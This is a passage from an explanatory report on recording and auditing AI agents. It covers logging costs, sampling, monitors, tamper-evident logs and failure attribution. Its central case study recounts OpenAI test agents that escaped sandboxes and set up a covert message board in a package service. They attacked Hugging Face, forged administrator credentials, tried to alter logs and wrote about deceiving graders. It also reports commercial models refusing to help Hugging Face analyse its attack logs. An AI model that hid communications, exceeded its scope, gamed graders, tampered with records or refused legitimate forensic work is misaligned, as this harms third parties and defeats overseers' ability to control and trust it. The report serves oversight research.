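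A checkpoint delays each call. Nian and colleagues timed 1,000 consecutive calls through the Aegis gateway and found a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with 1% of calls delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median delay, forty calls would add about a third of a second to a task. Few users would notice, because a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to reply, according to the same paper.

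Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). These tests are small too, and a checkpoint that misses 6% of attacks would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of blocking all 48. Nian and colleagues credit Aegis to Yuan and colleagues, and one of Nian's co-authors is named Aojie Yuan, so they seem to be reporting on a collaborator's tool.

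The false alarms could cause much longer delays than the checks. If they occur independently, the share of forty-call tasks with at least one is

1 − 0.988⁴⁰ ≈ 38%

and each may have to wait for a person to clear it. A company that wants only the records can let every call through and avoid this cost.

Percentages can mislead when the delay is fixed, because they depend on how long the task takes. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a prototype that records and verifies agents' actions, adding about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. That made a minimal task 65.9% slower, because the task originally took only about four milliseconds. On a batch of fifty parallel tasks, the slowdown was 4.4%. A fixed delay of a few milliseconds is negligible for most agents, which spend seconds or minutes waiting for a language model. In tests on agent workloads of this kind, *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems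 for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) found that tracing with OpenTelemetry added 0.1% to the time per request.

### Storing the hops

The volume of records that a company holds once it starts deleting old ones is

V = r × h × b × d

where r is the number of requests a day, h the hops per request, b the bytes per record and d the number of days the company keeps each record. Take 100,000 requests a day, 40 hops per request, 5 kilobytes per record and 180 days, which is close to the six-month minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for the logs of high-risk systems. This gives 20 gigabytes a day and 3.6 terabytes in all, which fits on a single hard disk.

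The 5 kilobytes is the weakest of these assumptions. It allows for times, identifiers and a page or two of text, but a hop that carries a contract or fifty search results needs more. The traces in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* averaged 4.6 megabytes per request, and the largest reached 27.46 megabytes. Spread over 40 hops, the average is 115 kilobytes per hop, 23 times the assumed figure. At that size, the company would hold 82.8 terabytes.

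### Storing the model log

The model log can take up more space than all the other records together, because each request to the model usually repeats the earlier conversation. Suppose a request leads to 50 model calls, and each call adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The first input has 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 100,000. A log that stores every input whole contains

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 50 × 51 / 2 = 2,550,000 tokens

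A log that stores only the additions contains 100,000. In general, for n calls, the full log is (n + 1)/2 times as large, so the waste grows with the length of the task.

*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured this growth in eight software packages for building agents. In one test, an agent read the same two-kilobyte status file 200 times, about 400 kilobytes of text in total. LangGraph, which saves the full message history at every step, used 323 megabytes of disk space.

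They fitted each package's storage S to the number of rounds T with S ∝ T^α. Doubling the rounds doubles the storage if α is 1 and quadruples it if α is 2. Three packages that saved the full history had an α between 1.74 and 1.95. OpenAI's package, which adds each message to its record once, had an α of 0.73.

If the company logs only additions, an auditor can miss compaction. The company can avoid this by storing each block of text once, under a hash of its content, and keeping a list of hashes for every call. An auditor can then rebuild each input exactly. In the example, the lists contain 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes add 41 kilobytes to about 400 kilobytes of text, assuming four bytes per token.

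Yu and colleagues tested storage of this kind on records from seven packages. The records shrank to between a fifth and a thirty-third of their original size, and all 310 files passed the checks after restoration. In a separate test on six of the packages, they rebuilt the conversation behind each of 194 model calls from the packages' ordinary records. They needed a second log to know where each call began and ended, but the lists of hashes would supply that information. Some packages also kept the developer's standing instructions in code rather than in the stored conversation, so an auditor would need the right version of that code.

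### What the storage costs

The costs in the table assume a storage price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what large cloud providers listed for ordinary storage in 2025. A company can scale the results to its own contract price. All rows use 100,000 requests a day and 180 days, and the model-log rows also use 50 model calls per request.

| What the company keeps | Volume | Cost per month |
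|---|---|---|
| 40 hops per request at 5 KB each | 3.6 TB | $83 |
| Traces of 4.6 MB per request | 82.8 TB | $1,904 |
| Model log, additions only | 7.2 TB | $166 |
| Model log, each block once with lists of hashes | 7.9 TB | $182 |
| Model log, every input whole | 183.6 TB | $4,223 |

Even the most expensive option costs about 0.14 cents per request for the full 180 days. By comparison, just processing the same 2.55 million tokens with the model would cost about 26 cents at a very low price of ten cents per million.

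Real bills could be lower, since few requests need 50 model calls, or higher, since services that index logs for fast searching charge more than plain storage. At an assumed 50 cents per gigabyte ingested, such a service would charge $15,300 a month for the full model log and $300 for the hop records.

Agents can also leave behind much more than messages. Yu and colleagues examined a working system that prepares price quotes for a supply chain. Its median task left 715 kilobytes, but one task left 131 megabytes, of which only 2.6 megabytes were the documents it had to deliver. According to the operator, the system had accumulated about 56 gigabytes over roughly a thousand rounds of work, or about 56 megabytes a round. If each request left that much, 100,000 requests a day would produce about 1,000 terabytes in 180 days. Storing that would cost about $23,000 a month, which is still less than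 a cent per request.

### Keeping only a sample

Engineers have long reduced this overhead by recording only some requests. In 2010 Benjamin Sigelman and colleagues at Google described Dapper, the company's tracing system, which at first recorded about one request in 1,024. In their test on web search, tracing every request increased the average response time by about 16%, while tracing one in 1,024 had no measurable effect. They argued that sampling misses little in a busy service, because a pattern that matters will occur thousands of times.

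That reasoning works well for faults that recur. Suppose a bug affects one request in a thousand, and the company handles 100,000 requests a day and records 1% of them. The bug occurs about 100 times a day, so the sample contains about one case a day, and the chance of recording at least one in a week is over 99.9%. One example may be enough for an engineer to fix the bug. But a later example doesn't help an auditor who needs the trace of one particular email.

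Newer tracing software can wait until a request has ended before deciding whether to keep its trace. It holds the spans in memory and applies rules to the whole trace, for example to keep every failed or unusually slow request and 1% of the rest. This finds rare faults much better than choosing requests at random when they start. It doesn't make the system any faster, though, because the modules still have to create and send every span before the software can throw some away.

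Rules like these tend to discard the traces an auditor wants. Suppose the office assistant mails one client's contract to another client's accountant. No module reports an error, the request takes the usual time and the mail module returns "sent". By the time the accountant complains the next day, the software has probably deleted the trace.

The company could add a rule that keeps every request with a side effect. This is a good rule, but it relies on the modules to report their side effects correctly. The weather tool that secretly sent users' queries to an analytics service would look like a harmless lookup, so the software might delete the only trace of what the tool did.

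Waiting until a request ends to decide whether to keep its trace is also awkward when work continues after the reply. Suppose a request schedules a job to run an hour later. If the software decides five minutes after the last span, it may discard the request's trace before the job runs. The company would then have a record of what the job did but not of who asked for it.

It made sense for Dapper to sample, because Google's search engine answered an enormous number of very short requests. Requests to agents are slower and fewer, so tracing all of them adds proportionally much less overhead. In the example above, recording only 1% of requests would cut the monthly bill for hop records from $83 to 83 cents, and few companies would give up 99% of their evidence for that saving.

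### Reading the records

Reading a record costs much more than storing it. The best public cost figures come from AI companies that use automated readers to catch dangerous behaviour as it happens.

Anthropic reports that its first constitutional classifiers, models that screened Claude's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, increased computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse 0.38% more harmless queries. The successor, which Anthropic introduced in January 2026, adds about 1% to computing costs.

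Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain how the cost fell. An intermediate version used two classifiers. A cheap one read everything and passed about 10% of exchanges to a better one that cost about three times as much to run. If the better classifier costs c per exchange, the average cost is

c/3 + 0.1c ≈ 0.43c

and the cheap classifier accounts for 77% of it, which is also the share they report. The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of values the main model has already computed. A probe costs almost nothing to run. The complete system costs less than a fortieth as much as a single good classifier that reads everything, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

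Google has a similar arrangement, according to *Exstill* (2026). A probe passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model, and the two together do better than the larger model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. *Exstill* points out that in such a system the larger model sees only what the probe flags, so anything the probe misses goes unread.

Most companies can't use a probe, because it needs the model's internal values and a company that rents its model doesn't have them. Such a company would have to run a separate model to read the traffic. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that using a small Claude model to screen a larger one's traffic added about 25% to the cost of running the larger one.

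Anthropic's classifiers also have a narrower task than an auditor. In the published tests, they screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and assessed each reply together with its conversation. Checking what an agent did with its tools takes more work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) puts the compute needed to monitor its most capable models at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, although this varies widely between workloads.

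OpenAI also starts with detectors that use little compute, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute and go through the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI doesn't say which stage uses most of the 20%. One likely reason the figure is so much higher than Anthropic's is that the investigators read long sequences.

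The 20% applies to OpenAI's own training, testing and internal use. In September the company extended similar monitoring to all customers' use of tools with its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says this takes significant compute but gives no figure.

People have to follow up on the alerts. For the most serious ones, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The number of alerts can be small. IT Brief Australia reported in March 2026 that an earlier OpenAI monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, and none of the highest severity. Many of the 1,000 came from deliberate tests.

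As the alert rate rises, reviewers' pay quickly becomes the largest expense. If a monitor flags 0.05% of 100,000 requests a day and each flag takes 15 minutes to check, the company needs 12.5 hours of work a day. At $50 an hour, that costs $18,750 a month, more than four times the cost of storing every model input in full. If a checkpoint with Aegis's false-alarm rate screened all four million hops, it would raise 48,000 false alarms a day, which would take a hundred people to clear even at one minute each.

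An audit after the event is much cheaper, because auditors read only the traces relevant to a complaint. If the company receives ten complaints a month and each takes a day to investigate, the work costs $4,000 a month at the same hourly rate, however many requests the system handled. This figure doesn't measure how often the auditors, human or automated, reach the right answer.

### Engineering and privacy

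Engineering costs depend on the system, and there are few published figures. Suppose an engineer needs four weeks to add spans to the office assistant's search and mail modules and to pass identifiers between them. At $75 an hour, the work would cost $12,000, enough to pay for storing the 3.6 terabytes of hop records for twelve years.

Someone also has to keep the recorders working as the software around them changes. Cui and colleagues built Agent-Warden with two methods of storing its data, because some versions of the Linux kernel lack a feature that the better method needs. A company with some computers that have the feature and some that don't would have to test both methods.

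Larger changes can be expensive and slow. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems and had to decide for each workload whether it could resume. OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Most of this came from security measures rather than logging, but a company that finds records missing after an incident may have to rebuild its systems under similar pressure.

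Complete records also create a privacy problem, because they contain whatever the modules handled. When the office assistant mails a contract, the file passes over three hops, so a recorder that stores every message in full keeps three more copies of it. An engineer who is not allowed to open the company's contracts could read them in the log.

The company could store a hash of the file instead. This protects the contents and saves space, and an auditor who has the original file can confirm that it's the one the assistant sent. But if somebody has since replaced or deleted the file, the auditor can't find out what the original contained.

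Deletion is harder still. European data-protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and people can often ask them to erase it. In a model log that stores every input in full, a customer's address from the start of a 50-call task appears 50 times. Storing each block once leaves a single copy, but other customers' records may refer to the same block. Yu and colleagues point out that the company has to count these references and delete the block when none remain.

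They also warn that hashes can reveal information. Anyone who can look up a hash can guess a short sentence, such as "the application was refused", compute its hash and check whether the store contains it. They advise keeping each customer organisation's records in a separate store and adding a secret value before hashing where this matters. Separate stores lose some of the savings, because two organisations can no longer share a block.

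### Is full logging impractical?

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that companies can't record everything. Their example is a bank whose agents check new clients' identities, credit histories and compliance risks. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents, keeping and processing the data becomes impractically expensive. The data is also spread over several organisations that don't share it. Automated monitoring adds computing costs, and people have to review the alerts. They cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day.

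They propose matching monitoring to risk. A bank would watch an agent that checks loan applications much more closely than one that summarises meetings, and would log selected events instead of every step. They compare this to network security, where companies came to record perhaps one data packet in a thousand.

Srikumar and Nguyen give no figure for the cost of logging, and the calculations above don't support the claim that keeping the records is impractical. A bank with 100,000 requests a day would pay between $83 and $23,000 a month for storage. A bank with a thousand times as many requests would pay a thousand times as much, but its bill for running the models would grow at the same rate. Scale would be a problem only if a cost grew faster than the number of requests. Within a task, the full model log grows faster than the number of calls, but storing each block once largely prevents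 this.

Their case is much stronger on processing. For monitoring, they cite the increase of over 20% from Anthropic's first classifiers, though they note that it later fell to about 1%. OpenAI's more recent figure of 20% supports them better, because it comes from monitoring agents that use tools. A bank that rents its models and reads everything with a separate model could pay about as much, and it would still need people to check the alerts. Matching this work to risk makes sense, because a bank that has kept its meeting-summary agent's records can still read them after a complaint.

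The same approach is riskier for recording. The bank would have to decide in advance which agents and steps could cause harm, but an agent that summarises meetings may process details of redundancies or a planned merger. If it discloses them and the bank has logged one request in a thousand, an investigator will almost certainly find no record of the disclosure. Privacy is a better reason than cost to record less about some agents, and the bank can then still record who called which module and when, with hashes in place of the text.

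Srikumar and Nguyen's point about data spread over several organisations also applies however much the bank spends. The bank may be able to afford storage for all 40 hops per request, but if eight of them take place inside a credit agency's systems, it can get those records only if the agency agrees to share them.

Storage costs very little for smaller systems. If the office assistant handles 1,000 requests a day with seven hops each, 180 days of hop records at 5 kilobytes each take up 6.3 gigabytes and cost about 15 cents a month. The company's main expense is the engineer's four weeks of work, followed by the time it takes to decide who may read the records.

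## Can the records be trusted, and who holds them?

A complete record helps an auditor only if it is accurate and its holder will share it. Both conditions came into question after July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a report that describes the evidence in unusual detail.

### The Hugging Face incident

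OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. It intended the agents to work alone.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal OpenAI service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes.

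OpenAI later invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data.

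### A package service that carried messages

If OpenAI had drawn a message graph of the test beforehand, the graph would have had a line from each sandbox to the package service and no lines between sandboxes. That would have been an accurate picture of the connections, but it would have hidden who could communicate. Any two of the 1,200 agents could reach each other through the service, which makes

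1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400

possible pairs. The test therefore broke the fourth condition for a sufficient model log, that no other channel exists, and it did so through the kind of shared mechanism that Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about.

The agents wrote their messages as the names of folders that other agents could read. METR found that the ordinary permissions for installing packages were enough to do this, so a reviewer who checked only what each agent was allowed to do would have found nothing wrong.

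The package service was also the easiest place to record the messages. Everything on the board passed through it, so recording there would have covered every pair of agents that used the board. But OpenAI had set up the service to deliver software, and nobody was checking its folder names for conversations.

Some OpenAI staff had noticed the messages much earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run left the first one on 12 May, when it asked others for a missing file. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop.

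The service failed on 4 July under the load of the agents' activity. OpenAI rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it had found. The rebuild erased the board, but the leaders responsible for the response still didn't know about the board or what it meant, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents had a new board running the next day. By then two groups of staff had seen the old board, so a lack of records doesn't explain why the problem returned.

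### What the investigators had

METR worked mainly from a copy of the main message board and a set of transcripts, each containing an agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote along the way.

| Record | Contents | Gaps and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts | Each agent's actions and its written reasoning | No times for individual actions; small parts missing from most transcripts; some cut off early |
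| Copy of the main message board | About 1.2 million entries, which made up the 70,000 messages and files | No messages sent by other routes; possible changes before OpenAI made the copy |

Finding the right transcripts took several attempts. OpenAI first supplied about 285 that contained signs of the break-in. For METR's third visit, it searched for transcripts that mentioned the board's address and found 1,196, some of them already in the first set. That search worked because the address was known by then. An auditor who had tens of thousands of transcripts but had never heard of the board would not have had an address to search for.

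The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. OpenAI told METR that it couldn't recover the times of individual actions with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact times. The charts in METR's report are therefore a good guide to how a day unfolded, but less reliable for the order of actions a few minutes apart.

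To estimate how much the transcripts were missing, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the margin of error on the 90% figure is about six percentage points. METR could not have estimated this well from the transcripts alone, because it needed the board as a second record of the same events.

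The board was also incomplete, though OpenAI estimates that it held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through the package service. Agents also shared files through outside services, but METR believes they sent only a small minority of their messages that way.

A more serious doubt is whether agents altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July they had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the package service, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR saw agents try to do this but never saw them succeed, and it thinks significant changes are unlikely. It couldn't rule them out because it had no transcripts of the runs in which agents took over those computers.

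The two reports also disagree about how many credentials an agent found. Both say that on 10 July, at about 09:40, the agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board, but METR counts two and OpenAI counts 14. METR left much of its reading to AI agents that sometimes made mistakes, which may explain the difference.

### What the models' reasoning showed

The agents' written reasoning (often called the chain of thought) was the most revealing evidence. Hugging Face's server records could show that somebody had broken in, but only the reasoning could show that one agent had described its own conduct as "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope" and then continued. Other agents read about the attack on the board, wrote that it was unethical and declined to take part. An auditor needs to know about both the agent that continued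 and those that declined to establish responsibility.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read this kind of reasoning, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. In its technical report, OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it had by August would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI later tested that claim by replaying the recorded activity with its newer monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent check of this result.

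The 30-hour figure depends on what OpenAI counts as the escape. In its August timeline, agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, and a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data at 04:38 on 11 July, more than 76 hours later. An alert 30 hours before the breach fits better with another escape, which the same report places on the night of 9 July. OpenAI may have had good reasons to count from the later escape, but that choice leaves open whether the monitors would have reacted to the earlier one.

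The monitors may also have had an advantage in the replay. OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour in its reviews of past training and test runs. If the system it replayed included those improvements, the test was easier than detecting the behaviour for the first time.

Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model found a way to reach the internet during a training run from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is a good result, but an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June OpenAI had an alert, a correct explanation of its cause and two weeks to stop the attack.

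Written reasoning may become harder to use for auditing. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI has changed the design of its models so that they can compute for longer before producing each piece of reasoning text. This seems to make the models more capable, but they may write down less of their thinking, in which case even a complete log of the text would show less about why a model acted.

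### Making later changes visible

A company can't always stop somebody from changing a log, but it can make sure that an auditor will notice. Records with this property are called tamper-evident. The usual method is a hash chain, which uses the same short fingerprints of text that identify a tool's schema or a stored file. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the function that computes a fingerprint, then

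hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where ‖ means that the two texts are joined together. Each hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it, and therefore on every earlier entry.

Suppose the office assistant's log has 1,000 entries, and an administrator changes the recipient's address in entry 400. The stored hash h₄₀₀ no longer matches the entry. If the administrator replaces h₄₀₀ with a correct one, h₄₀₁ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

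An administrator who can write to the whole log can recompute all 601 hashes in a fraction of a second. The chain therefore protects the log from the administrator only if the company keeps a copy of the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't reach. That copy also reveals whether somebody has cut entries off the end, because a shortened chain is otherwise still valid. If the company saves the latest hash elsewhere every minute, an intruder can rewrite at most the last minute of the log undetected.

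A digital signature adds proof of who wrote an entry. The recorder signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This works only while the private key stays secret. On 13 July OpenAI's agents obtained the key that the package service used to sign its access credentials and used it to forge administrator credentials, which the service accepted. If the service had kept a key for signing its logs in the same place, the agents could probably have forged log entries too.

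Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a way to limit this damage in 1998. The recorder protects each entry with a secret key and then replaces the key with its own hash:

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

The logging computer makes a new key for each entry by hashing the previous key, which it then deletes. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who steals the key at entry 1,000 can forge that entry and later ones, but can't convincingly alter the 999 before it. A separate trusted computer keeps the first key, from which it can work out all the others and check the log.

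Another protection is to send each entry straight to storage that the agent can't write to. The storage accepts new entries from the recorder and refuses every request to change or delete old ones. It should run on a separate computer, with credentials that don't exist in the agent's environment. Some agents in the July incident realised that they could edit log files inside their own sandboxes, but concluded that these weren't the copies that counted. METR believes they were right.

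Continuous copying to such storage would have removed most of the doubt about the message board. OpenAI copied the board after the agents had gained control of the service. Copying each message as the agents wrote it would have preserved the board as it stood before then.

These protections add little overhead. A 32-byte hash adds 0.6% to a five-kilobyte record, or 128 megabytes a day for a system that handles 100,000 requests a day with 40 hops each. Keeping the keys and the storage out of reach takes more work, because somebody has to manage accounts that the system's ordinary administrators can't use.

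### A protected entry can still be false

A hash chain protects an entry from the moment the recorder writes it, but it doesn't check whether the entry is true. If the office assistant's mail module returns "sent" without sending anything, the chain preserves the word "sent". If the recorder never learns of an event, the chain has no gap, because the next entry follows the last one the recorder wrote.

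METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined were false in places, although every case it noticed was small and obvious. It looked for subtler cases and found none, but it acknowledges that a skilful falsification might be undetectable. Hash chains and signatures wouldn't have helped, because the false parts were already there when the transcripts were recorded.

OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring. It states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate records had affected the logs given to its automated graders and monitors. METR hadn't seen that report before publishing its own, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside METR's remit.

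Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record from the one METR received, in which case the investigators didn't work from the most reliable evidence. Both could also be true if OpenAI never observed the cases METR found, but then its statement is weak evidence of how reliable the logs are. An outside reader can't tell which explanation is right.

To catch a false entry in one module's log, an auditor needs a record of the same event from a second module that the first doesn't control. The table compares this protection with the others.

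| Problem | Hash chain with the latest hash kept elsewhere | Storage the agent can't write to | Second record from another module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes an old entry | Reveals it | Prevents it | Reveals it if the records differ |
| Somebody deletes the newest entries | Reveals it up to the last saved hash | Prevents it | Reveals it if the other record is intact |
| The recorder misses an event | No help | No help | Reveals it if the other module recorded the event |
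| An entry is false when written | No help | No help | Reveals it if the other record is true |

OpenAI now does something similar for sensitive work. According to Diario TI, in the final stage of its monitoring an automated investigator compares an agent's transcript with network logs and other technical records before deciding whether to alert a person. The comparison is most useful when the agent can't access the network logs either. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to a whole research cluster, so any second recorder on that cluster would have been at risk.

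The agents' reasoning was also a useful check. They wrote openly about wanting to deceive the software that they thought would grade them, and METR saw no sign that they were interested in altering the reasoning itself, though it isn't sure why. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents were trying to mislead human reviewers. An agent that did want to mislead reviewers would have a motive to write false reasoning, so we can't assume that agents' reasoning will be honest in other cases.

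### Records in several hands

No single organisation had a complete record of the July attack. OpenAI had the transcripts and the package service, and Hugging Face had the records of its own servers. The agents also worked through an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and stored files in a user's account at a service OpenAI calls Organization 1.

No trace identifier linked these records, and it took days to connect them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate its package service, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account.

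Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's package service. These three matches were enough to show that the companies were probably investigating the same incident. If the agents had left fewer distinctive traces, or if one company had deleted its records within a week, the link might have taken much longer to find.

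A company may have the records and still be unable to read them. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face first asked commercial AI models to analyse its logs of the attack. They refused because the logs were full of attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own hardware.

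Divided custody also helps an auditor. Hugging Face reports cutting off access to its systems on 13 July. In the transcripts that OpenAI supplied, agents write at about that time that their credentials have stopped working. The two records support each other, and anyone falsifying that part of the story would have had to alter records at both companies.

Suppose the office assistant's company rents its language model and its mail service and runs everything else itself. Most companies that use AI agents divide their records in a similar way. The retention periods below are assumptions.

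| Holder | What it has | Keeps it for |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text the model processed, the exact model version and the state of its cache | 30 days |
| The company (the deployer) | The orchestrating program's records, the model log, search results and approvals | 180 days |
| Mail operator | The file as sent, the filter's decision and the mail server's acceptance | 90 days |

The complete trace lasts only as long as the shortest of these periods, here 30 days. If the supplier's accountant complains after 60 days, the company can still find out what the mail operator sent, but it may not be able to tell which version of the model chose the file. After 120 days it has only its own records, where the only evidence that the email left the company is the word "sent".

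Articles 19 and 26 of the EU's AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control. A deployer would probably not break this rule if an outside mail service deleted its own records after 90 days.

The company can depend less on the other holders by asking for a signed receipt each time data passes to another organisation. The mail operator, for example, would return a signed, timestamped hash of the message it received. If the company had kept its own copy of the message, it could then prove what it had handed over even after the operator deleted everything. Its contracts could also require each holder to stop deleting relevant records as soon as anyone reports a problem, though this helps only if the report arrives before the shortest retention period ends.

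Whoever holds the records decides how outsiders may use them. METR could ask OpenAI for data but couldn't search the company's systems. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out both the first message boards in May and the later attack on its own systems. It could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

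METR reports that OpenAI was forthcoming and supplied more data whenever asked, and that no redaction hid anything important to its conclusions except where METR says so. METR stands by those conclusions, but admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. The admission is a good reason to trust METR's honesty, but it also shows how much outside investigators can depend on staying on good terms with the companies they investigate.

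Investigators also depend on the company's staff. METR spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety department, and Understanding AI reports that one of them had worked with METR as part of his job. He said the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, employees who fear for their jobs may tell future investigators less.

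### Finding the author without a log

Sometimes nobody has the records, and only the text the agents produced survives. Nian and colleagues report experiments with implicit execution tracing, a method that tries to work out from a text which agent wrote each part.

The method has to be in place before the agents start. Each agent gets its own secret key, which slightly shifts which of the likely next words its model chooses. A reader doesn't notice the difference. Later, a program with the keys can test each stretch of text for each key's pattern, and estimate which agent wrote it and where one agent took over from another.

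In ordinary settings, the method scored between 0.82 and 0.87 at attributing individual tokens to agents. If that score is the share of tokens attributed correctly, the method would assign 130 to 180 tokens of a 1,000-token answer to the wrong agent. It looks for patterns in the wording, so an auditor can still use it after someone has removed the agents' names from the text.

Even a perfect version would recover only part of a trace. It could show that a certain subagent wrote the paragraph with the wrong bank account number, but not which document the subagent had read or whether anyone had approved the payment. The method also requires control over how the model picks its words, which a company that rents its model may not have. In the office assistant, one language model writes all the text, so the author of the email is already known. The missing evidence is about the file, the filter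 and the mail server, none of which leaves a pattern in the wording.

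## Can auditors find the cause in a complete record?

Suppose the office assistant's company has a trustworthy trace of every hop, and a supplier complains that its accountant received the wrong contract. The auditor can read everything that happened but still has to work out which module went wrong and when.

Researchers use the term failure attribution for identifying, from the record of a failed run, which module caused the failure and at which step. A step is one action by one module, such as a search or a model's reply. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well language models attribute failures, mostly on systems where several agents work together.

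### What counts as the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a collection of failed runs called Who&When. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let τ be a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τᵢₜ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. The decisive mistakes are

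C(τ) = {(i, t) : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τᵢₜ) = 0}

If the record contains several causes, the earliest is the right answer. A reader gets one mark for naming the agent and another for giving the exact step number.

Three experts labelled 184 failed runs from 127 systems. This took them about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run, because they had to follow each agent's reasoning and sometimes visit the websites it had used. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

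In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for TraceElephant, their collection of 220 failed runs. They look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent misses it, they blame the checker, because the run could still have been saved until then. Under the Who&When rule, they would blame the agent that invented the fact.

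The three people who labelled TraceElephant agreed fairly well before discussing their answers, scoring 0.72 for the module and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the paper also describes dividing the runs among the three, so it is unclear how many runs had more than one labeller.

### The first results

Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o read the logs in several ways. It named the agent at fault most often, 53.5% of the time, when given the whole log at once. It found the step at fault most often, 14.2% of the time, when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first decisive mistake it saw. On the shorter logs, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing when given the whole log, finding the right step about 13% of the time compared with 19% for guessing.

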